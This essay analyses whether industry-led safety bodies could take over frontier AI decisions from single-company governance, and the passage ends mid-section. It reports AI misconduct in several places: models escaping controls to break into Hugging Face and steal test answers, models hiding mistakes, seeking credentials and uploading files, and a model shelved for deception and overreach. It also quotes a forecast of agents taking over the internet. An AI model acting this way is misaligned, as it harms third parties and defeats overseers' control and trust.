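# Whether industry-led safety bodies can replace single-company governance of frontier AI decisions

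## Frontier AI decisions, who makes them, and what an industry body can do

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each decides for itself when to train a new model, how to test it, who may use it and when to sell it. Many of these are ordinary business choices, but some are high-stakes decisions, meaning choices about training, internal use, release, withdrawal, security or pace that could cause or prevent large-scale harm.

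Companies in other industries have sometimes handed comparable choices to an industry body, or consortium, which is an organisation that competitors found, fund and run together. Company governance is the set of rules, committees, boards and officers through which one developer decides for itself. An industry body might take over one decision from company governance and not another, or only part of one, so whether it can replace company governance needs to be asked separately for each decision and its parts.

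### The decisions

Developers can halt their own training runs, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and that hold was still in force in mid-August.

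Internal use is a separate decision, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. The developer's own staff and automated research systems run it with access to code and networks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to see which could safely resume. Some of these decisions must be made quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

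When a company releases a model, it decides who gets it, in what form and with which safeguards. Withdrawing the model reverses that decision. Securing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matters because anyone who steals a copy has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

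The last decision is whether to report an incident, to whom and how soon. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI disclosed all six in September, and the earliest dated from the previous October. The company now aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but allows longer for complex cases that involve third parties. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told the reporters that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, so the company was acting voluntarily.

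### How a company decides today

A developer governs frontier AI mainly through its safety framework, a published policy that ties model capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that month that the company no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The framework calls for sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and during development as well if the capability is Critical.

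Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or tests by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, the defences against each route to harm, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

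OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it may decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

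A company can still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, and launched GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards the same month. The threshold determines how much protection a model needs, and people inside the company judge whether it has enough.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Competitors' actions can therefore already affect the safety requirements of a company that decides alone.

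Anthropic (2023) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. The ninth version took effect in July 2026, less than three years after the first. Anthropic has added a check from outside its management through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that controls the company's board (Kahn, 2026). Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

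According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the board and the Trust must also both approve if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory committee, but it is still within one company, and Kahn expects Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to put the structure under increasing pressure.

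### What the law already requires

Company governance is no longer purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, models above a high threshold of computing power (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, which includes summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how outsiders were involved (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

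Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

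The law largely leaves the content of the safeguards to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the means to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works similarly. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both regimes. Under it, OpenAI writes a safety and security report for each covered model, in which it justifies accepting the remaining risk. At least every six months, it decides whether the report for its most capable models needs an update. If it finds that it has departed from the code, it draws up a plan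 to correct this. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance with SB 53.

Both regimes therefore hold a company accountable, but neither gives it a complete definition of acceptable risk. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it determines those levels itself. An industry body could try to provide the missing definition.

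### Five powers an industry body might have

The powers below run from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Share information. The body passes warnings among its members, and each member does what it likes with them. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded, has done this since an agreement of March 2025 that covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities.
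2. Write standards. The body lays down common tests, thresholds or procedures. A standard on its own compels nobody.
3. Inspect. The body's staff, or assessors whom it chooses, examine a member's models, records and practices and compare them with the standard. The body settles what they look at.
4. Punish. The body makes a breach costly, through bad publicity, a fine, suspension or expulsion. An industry body that writes rules for its members and can punish breaches is a self-regulatory organisation, with or without legal authority behind it. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, has such authority.
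5. Decide for members. The body says yes or no before a member trains, uses or releases a model, and the member must comply.

Punishing a company for a bad decision is different from making the decision for it, though the two are easily confused. A body that punishes leaves the choice with the company and imposes a penalty afterwards if the company chooses badly.

Inspection can also be confused with embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors are supposed to have continuing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, that brings four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) into a secure environment on its premises to study its models, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised access at "employee level", but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces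 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) the pilot appears much more restrictive. Such assessors may find out a great deal, but the company can narrow their access. A body with the power to inspect would have its access written into the terms of membership.

### Four jobs inside one decision

"Substitute" is just as ambiguous as "industry body". A high-stakes decision contains four jobs, and someone has to do each of them.

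1. Setting the threshold: fixing in advance which result, on which test, will block an action or call for more safeguards.
2. Gathering the evidence: running the tests, investigating what they turn up and reporting where the model stands against the threshold.
3. Taking the decision: saying yes or no with authority, including in cases that the threshold does not settle.
4. Answering for it: carrying the legal duties, the penalties and damages, and the obligation to explain the choice to the public.

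A body that only shares information takes over none of these jobs, though it may help its members do them better. Standards can replace a company's own threshold, and inspection can replace its own evidence. Only the fifth power replaces the company's decision. Punishment takes over no job, but it gives members a reason to respect the common threshold and admit inspectors. None of the five powers moves the fourth job. Contracts can spread the cost of a mistake, but legal duties stay with whoever lawmakers assigned them to.

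### One release decision, walked through twice

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercially important model it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

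OpenAI did all four jobs itself. It set the threshold, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short of it. The evidence came from internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decided whether to release the model, and the board could have reversed that decision. OpenAI also bore the consequences. It lost a launch, and it would have had to answer to regulators and customers if it had released the model and caused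 harm.

If an industry body had set the threshold, it would have needed a shared test of deception and overreach with a fixed pass mark, and it would have had to revise both as models changed. "Worse than its predecessor" is a poor common rule because every member has a different predecessor, and the company with the worst-behaved old model would face the lowest bar. With a shared pass mark, no member could lower its bar because another member was lax, but OpenAI would still have run the tests and made the choice.

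If the body had gathered the evidence, its inspectors would have needed access to the unreleased model, its tools and the records of its behaviour. They would have had only weeks to examine them, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned its successor for October. The inspectors would also have seen the developer's secrets while working for an organisation that its rivals help to run.

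If the body had made the decision, its members might have preferred independent staff to cast the votes, because rival companies stand to gain from a competitor's delay. GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of a company holding back a model, and it is hard to see why a safety body would ever force a member to release a model against its wishes. Anthropic's policy expressly lets the company pause development whenever it sees fit. In practice, the fifth power would therefore only be a veto over releases that a company had already approved.

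Accountability is the hardest part of a release decision to transfer to an industry body. SB 53 places its duties on the developer that trained the model, and OpenAI could not transfer those duties by joining such a body. The members could set up a common fund to pay for damage from releases that the body had approved. Without an arrangement like this or a change in the law, OpenAI would be responsible for a decision made by others who were not accountable to anyone outside the industry.

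## The case for rival developers deciding together

Until 2026, the people who wanted AI development to slow down were mostly academics and sceptics. That summer, the founders and chief scientists of the leading developers joined them, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. These leaders argue that any company can slow down on its own but will lose ground to rivals that don't, so the rivals need a way to slow down together. They use the term "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance, without stopping development.

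Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The company promised to spend the following months working with governments, researchers and rival developers to find out whether a coordinated slowdown would be practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

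### A petition and a plan

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

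The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society may need the option to buy time, but each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that Washington back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now.

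The statement is good evidence that people with inside knowledge feel unable to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence for an industry body, because the signatories took their request to a government. Schulman came closest to asking for such a body by urging the companies, in a personal comment beneath the text, to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

Amodei (2026) published a plan in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he names two things that convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

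Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because he could not see how anyone would use the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He writes that trying to learn from them how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent that time on alignment (getting models to do what people intend).

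Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to, and ends with an attempt at agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. The part between them, which he calls democratic coordination, is the most relevant to an industry body. Frontier AI developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He argues that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit the talks but would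 not have to take part in them.

Agreeing on common safety standards is the second of the five powers set out earlier. A limit on the rate of progress is also a standard, but it would control much more of a company's work than a release test does. It would restrict what a developer may train and how much of the research its own models may do, months before there is a product to judge.

Altman quickly replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, posted that "Dario is right". Trent (2026), in the hostile commentary *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours.

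Two days later Altman added that safety frameworks like OpenAI's own had concentrated on the release of finished models and did not cover what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. He also wanted shared industry standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued the developers, alleging an agreement to slow down.

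These replies showed agreement among people who seldom agree, but none of them gave a rival any say over a training run. Amodei has since turned towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes the middle step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlines a law that would include speed limits. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he also warned in that essay against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. So the best-known advocate of joint decisions is not defending an industry body that works on its own.

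### The race as a game

Anthropic objects to acting alone because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats the remark, though he doubts that Amodei's measures match the danger. Axios compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player makes the choice that is best for itself and all end up worse off.

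In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to slow down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so it still races. B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Promising each other to slow down does not help, because the promise doesn't change these payoffs.

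Now add an industry body that catches a company breaking the agreement with probability *p* and fines it an amount *F*. A company that races loses *pF* on average. Slowing is a best choice for A when it brings at least as much as racing:

- if B slows, when 3 ≥ 4 − *pF*
- if B races, when 0 ≥ 1 − *pF*

Both conditions reduce to *pF* ≥ 1. If the body catches one breach in four (*p* = 0.25), the fine must be at least 4, which is everything a lone racer stands to gain. If it catches one in twenty, the fine must be at least 20, and it is hard to imagine companies agreeing to that in advance or paying it afterwards. A body that can never take more from a company than the 4 it gained by cheating has to catch at least a quarter of all breaches. Lost customers or expulsion could take the place of a monetary fine. Embedded evaluators raise *p*, which explains why Amodei calls them the key step for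 making any promise to slow down verifiable.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. Suppose each agrees to slow for as long as the other does, and to race forever after a breach. A company that cheats gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *w* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 1 whenever *w* is at least one third. Companies that care even moderately about the future could then keep the agreement without any fine, provided they can see each other's breaches. But recursive self-improvement might let the winner of one round pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, leaving no later rounds in which to punish it.

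The numbers in the table are also open to dispute. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that it is incredibly hard to coordinate against building more dangerous AI. Grace points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it, 4 is too high a value for racing while the other company slows, because the racer runs that risk too. If the value is 2.5 instead, A prefers to slow if it expects B to slow (3 against 2.5), and races only if it expects B to race. Two companies that trusted each other could then both slow down without any threat of a fine, and an industry body would only have to show each of them that the other was keeping its word. The fact that developers race today is consistent with either value, because two companies that distrust each other race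 in both cases.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

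Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by a margin *m*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *m*, which is worth about *s* − *m* to that team. Accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *m*/*e*, so the leader can be no safer than that without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls by half, then even without an agreement to slow down, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

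Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger of an AI race, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger can also grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. An industry body may help everyone by passing on warnings about a dangerous flaw, but it could make the race worse by letting members see exactly how close their rivals are. Reducing enmity, for example through a promise to share the benefits of success, might do more good than exchanging detailed progress reports.

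### Accidents, knowledge and commercial pressure

Advocates of joint decisions also point out that one company's accident can harm all the others. Their main example is from July 2026, when two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face and stole the answers. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion itself. It had already told the police by the time OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests days later, according to Nolan. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs.

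OpenAI shut down the research system, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, in addition to the training pauses described earlier. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The staff petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. In September Amodei argued that every frontier AI developer should act as if the same thing had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

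Governments may also respond to one company's model by restricting another's. Earlier that summer, US officials had made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Nolan reports that they then forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar capabilities. A developer that expects to be harmed by its rivals' mistakes has a reason to want a say in how those rivals work.

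The incident is a strong argument for telling others quickly, but a weaker one for letting the developers decide matters among themselves. Amodei himself says that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and the catastrophic version is his forecast. The companies that suffered the break-ins were not competing to build the most capable models. An industry body made up only of frontier AI developers would have had no seat for Hugging Face, which suffered the harm and noticed it before OpenAI did.

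A second argument is that developers have knowledge that outsiders lack. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems but needed OpenAI to link it to a model under test. Outsiders know how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes because Anthropic chose to publish the figure. A government that wanted to limit the pace of automated research would have to know which stages AI had taken over and which training runs were likely to produce a jump in capability. The people who know these things work for the developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. A danger that one company's testers have learned to recognise may go unnoticed in a rival's model.

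This is a good reason to let developers help write the standards and design the tests, but it does not show that they should also apply them. Evaluators embedded in the companies could learn much of what the developers know and report it to a public authority, and a disclosure law could require the companies to hand over the rest.

The third argument is that a shared limit would let an executive hold back a model without needing unusual courage. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market flotations, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI said that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. An executive who holds back a model alone has to explain to investors why a competitor is selling one. If all the developers had accepted the same limit, the executive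 could point out that competitors were obeying it too.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without such help, and competition does not always weaken safety. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and considers it a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure. But a company can copy a rival's good practice without falling behind, whereas slowing down would put it behind. Competition for staff is therefore more likely to spread better tests and safeguards than to lead a company to give up six months of progress.

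### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for deciding together well before the chief executives took an interest. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) they asked what developers should do when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, and they proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Developers, or assessors acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
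2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause related activities of their own.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it has met certain safety thresholds.

A pause in this sense differs from pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. Coordinated pausing has a practical advantage because a failed test gives every developer a definite moment to stop, whereas pacing requires them to agree on how to measure the speed of development, and there is no accepted way to do that.

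Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and a developer that refuses faces only public pressure. In the game, *F* is then the damage to its reputation, which may be small if its customers do not care. In another version, the developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. The agreement makes a breach clearer and can set a penalty for it, but each company still runs its own tests and can avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly.

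The version with a shared auditor is meant to fix this. One auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which have agreed to pause if any of their models fails. Because the same people apply the same tests everywhere, no company can pass by choosing an easier examiner. The auditor can also warn the other developers without sharing the failed model or its developer's secrets. This is close to an industry body with the power to inspect, and it raises *p* in the way the game requires. It still lacks *F*. Someone would have to penalize a developer that broke its agreement by continuing to train after the auditor's warning. In the strongest version, the law supplies the penalty by requiring developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

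The scheme encourages honest reporting. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and stops alone gets 0 while its rival gets 4, the worst outcome for it in the table, so it has a strong incentive to play down what it found. If the rival must stop too, both get 3, and the developer loses much less by reporting honestly. But joint pausing also gives a company that is far behind a reason to want to fail a test, because the leaders would have to stop work while it caught up. The rule that others pause only "related" activities limits this problem, but somebody must decide which activities are related, and a great deal of money depends on that decision.

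If such an agreement had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI's rivals would have had to stop whatever training was most likely to produce the same behaviour and show that their controls were adequate before resuming. Instead, OpenAI paused its own work, and no shared rule required anyone else to do so. It is hard to say whether a joint pause would have been worthwhile. It would have covered similar weaknesses at the other companies, but it would also have stopped several developers because of a failure at one. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, chiefly antitrust law. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised the antitrust problem again after Anthropic's call in June.

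### Developers who stay outside

One objection to all of these schemes is that some developers will not join. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear slowing down would give China the lead, as its openly downloadable models are closing the gap. President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown, and ABC News reports that the White House does not want to lose its edge.

Suppose that an outside developer keeps racing, and that this reduces what A and B each get by slowing together from 3 to 3 − *d*. The other numbers in the table stay the same, so racing still gives them 1 each. The pact is better than the race if 3 − *d* is greater than 1, which means *d* must be less than 2. If *d* is greater than 2, the objection succeeds, because A and B would both have done better without the pact.

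The outsider makes the pact harder to enforce even before that point. If B slows, A now gets 3 − *d* by slowing too and 4 − *pF* by breaching the pact, so the expected penalty *pF* must be at least 1 + *d*. When *d* is 1 and the body catches one breach in four, the fine must be 8 instead of 4.

*d* includes only the extra loss that comes from slowing down, such as customers who leave for the outsider, or the lost chance to have safer models in use before the outsider's models arrive. If a foreign developer's model caused a disaster that would have happened whether or not A and B slowed down, the loss would fall on them in every box of the table and would give them no reason to race. People who say that "China will do it anyway" often confuse these two kinds of loss.

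Amodei first answers that *d* can be small if the slowdown is modest. Going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", he writes, gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. This is plausible for a slight slowdown, but less plausible for the extra year or two he hopes to gain. If the outsiders are less than a year or two behind and don't slow down, they will reach the critical capabilities before the extra time is over.

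He therefore also wants to hold the outsiders back, and his plan for negotiating with China includes keeping export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports three bills for this purpose and believes that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the controls work, *d* stays low for longer.

The remaining answer is to bring in the outsiders. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with rival governments is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes,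 but this falls far short of a shared limit. He also wants governments to require domestic companies that refuse to join to give evaluators the same access that Anthropic has promised.

These answers show that the objection is not decisive. A pact among the leading developers can be worth having even if others stay out, so long as the members have a real lead and give up only part of it. But only governments can impose export controls, make treaties and place duties on companies that refuse to join. Without a government, the members could protect themselves by agreeing that the limit lapses when an outsider comes too close, but how long the pact lasted would then depend on the least cautious developer in the world. OpenAI's safety framework already makes a similar allowance for less careful competitors.

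## The case that industry bodies are captured or toothless

Critics of industry bodies often conflate two charges, capture and toothlessness. A body is captured when its founders write rules that they can afford to follow and their rivals cannot, or use it to delay a stricter law. It is toothless when it cannot detect members' violations or cannot punish them. The distinction matters for reform because more power would help a toothless body but make a captured one more harmful.

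Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was mainly worried that self-regulation would be toothless. He told NBC in September 2026 that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". He said politicians and law enforcement had to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, and that these had to be "a required thing" (Reuters, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). He did not oppose a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, but thought it too little without other safeguards. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that in December he urged the new Congress to pass sweeping AI laws.

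Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, told a conference in Amsterdam three days before the Gates interview that AI companies could not keep "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years. His reason was political. He saw an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI in the many data centre projects that Americans had cancelled, and expected it to get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he did not necessarily want tests before release. A month later he called warnings that AI is about to destroy humanity "apocalyptic hyperbole", according to *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg* (Lester, 2026).

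Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In his column *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that they are scared of their competition. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accuses the companies of wanting "cartel-like policy" (*AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, Information Age, 2026).

### Rules that only the founders can afford

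A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983.

Suppose the three developers that founded an industry body adopt a standard that costs every developer, regardless of size, $50 million a year for audits, secure test facilities and specialist staff. Five smaller developers each have annual sales of $200 million and a profit of $40 million. The standard turns that profit into a loss of $10 million, and all five leave the market. If half of their sales move to the founders, they gain $500 million. If 60% of that is profit, the founders earn another $300 million, or $100 million each. That is twice what the standard costs each founder, so they would have a financial reason to adopt it even if it did not improve safety.

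The strategy works only if outsiders have to comply. A voluntary body cannot force them to, so the founders need big customers, insurers or a government to make compliance a condition of doing business. For example, in the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), it would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could become mandatory rules for market access.

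The founders may not even have to pay the $50 million, because an industry body can adopt as its standard what its leading members already do. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, identifies twelve mechanisms that the big providers could adopt as a shared baseline for governing AI models in use, including identity checks on customers, filters on what a model produces and an off-switch. The big providers already operate all twelve, so this standard would cost them very little, while a newcomer would have to build whatever it lacked.

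A rule requiring developers to be able to turn off their models would exclude open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, however much they were willing to spend. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check who is using it and turn it off, but nobody can do that to a copy on a stranger's laptop. There may be good reasons for such a rule, since nobody could recall a dangerous model after people had downloaded it. But an industry body's founders have little reason to look for an alternative that open-weight developers could meet if they keep their own best models on their own servers.

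In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, warns that a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. He still takes the risks of misuse seriously.

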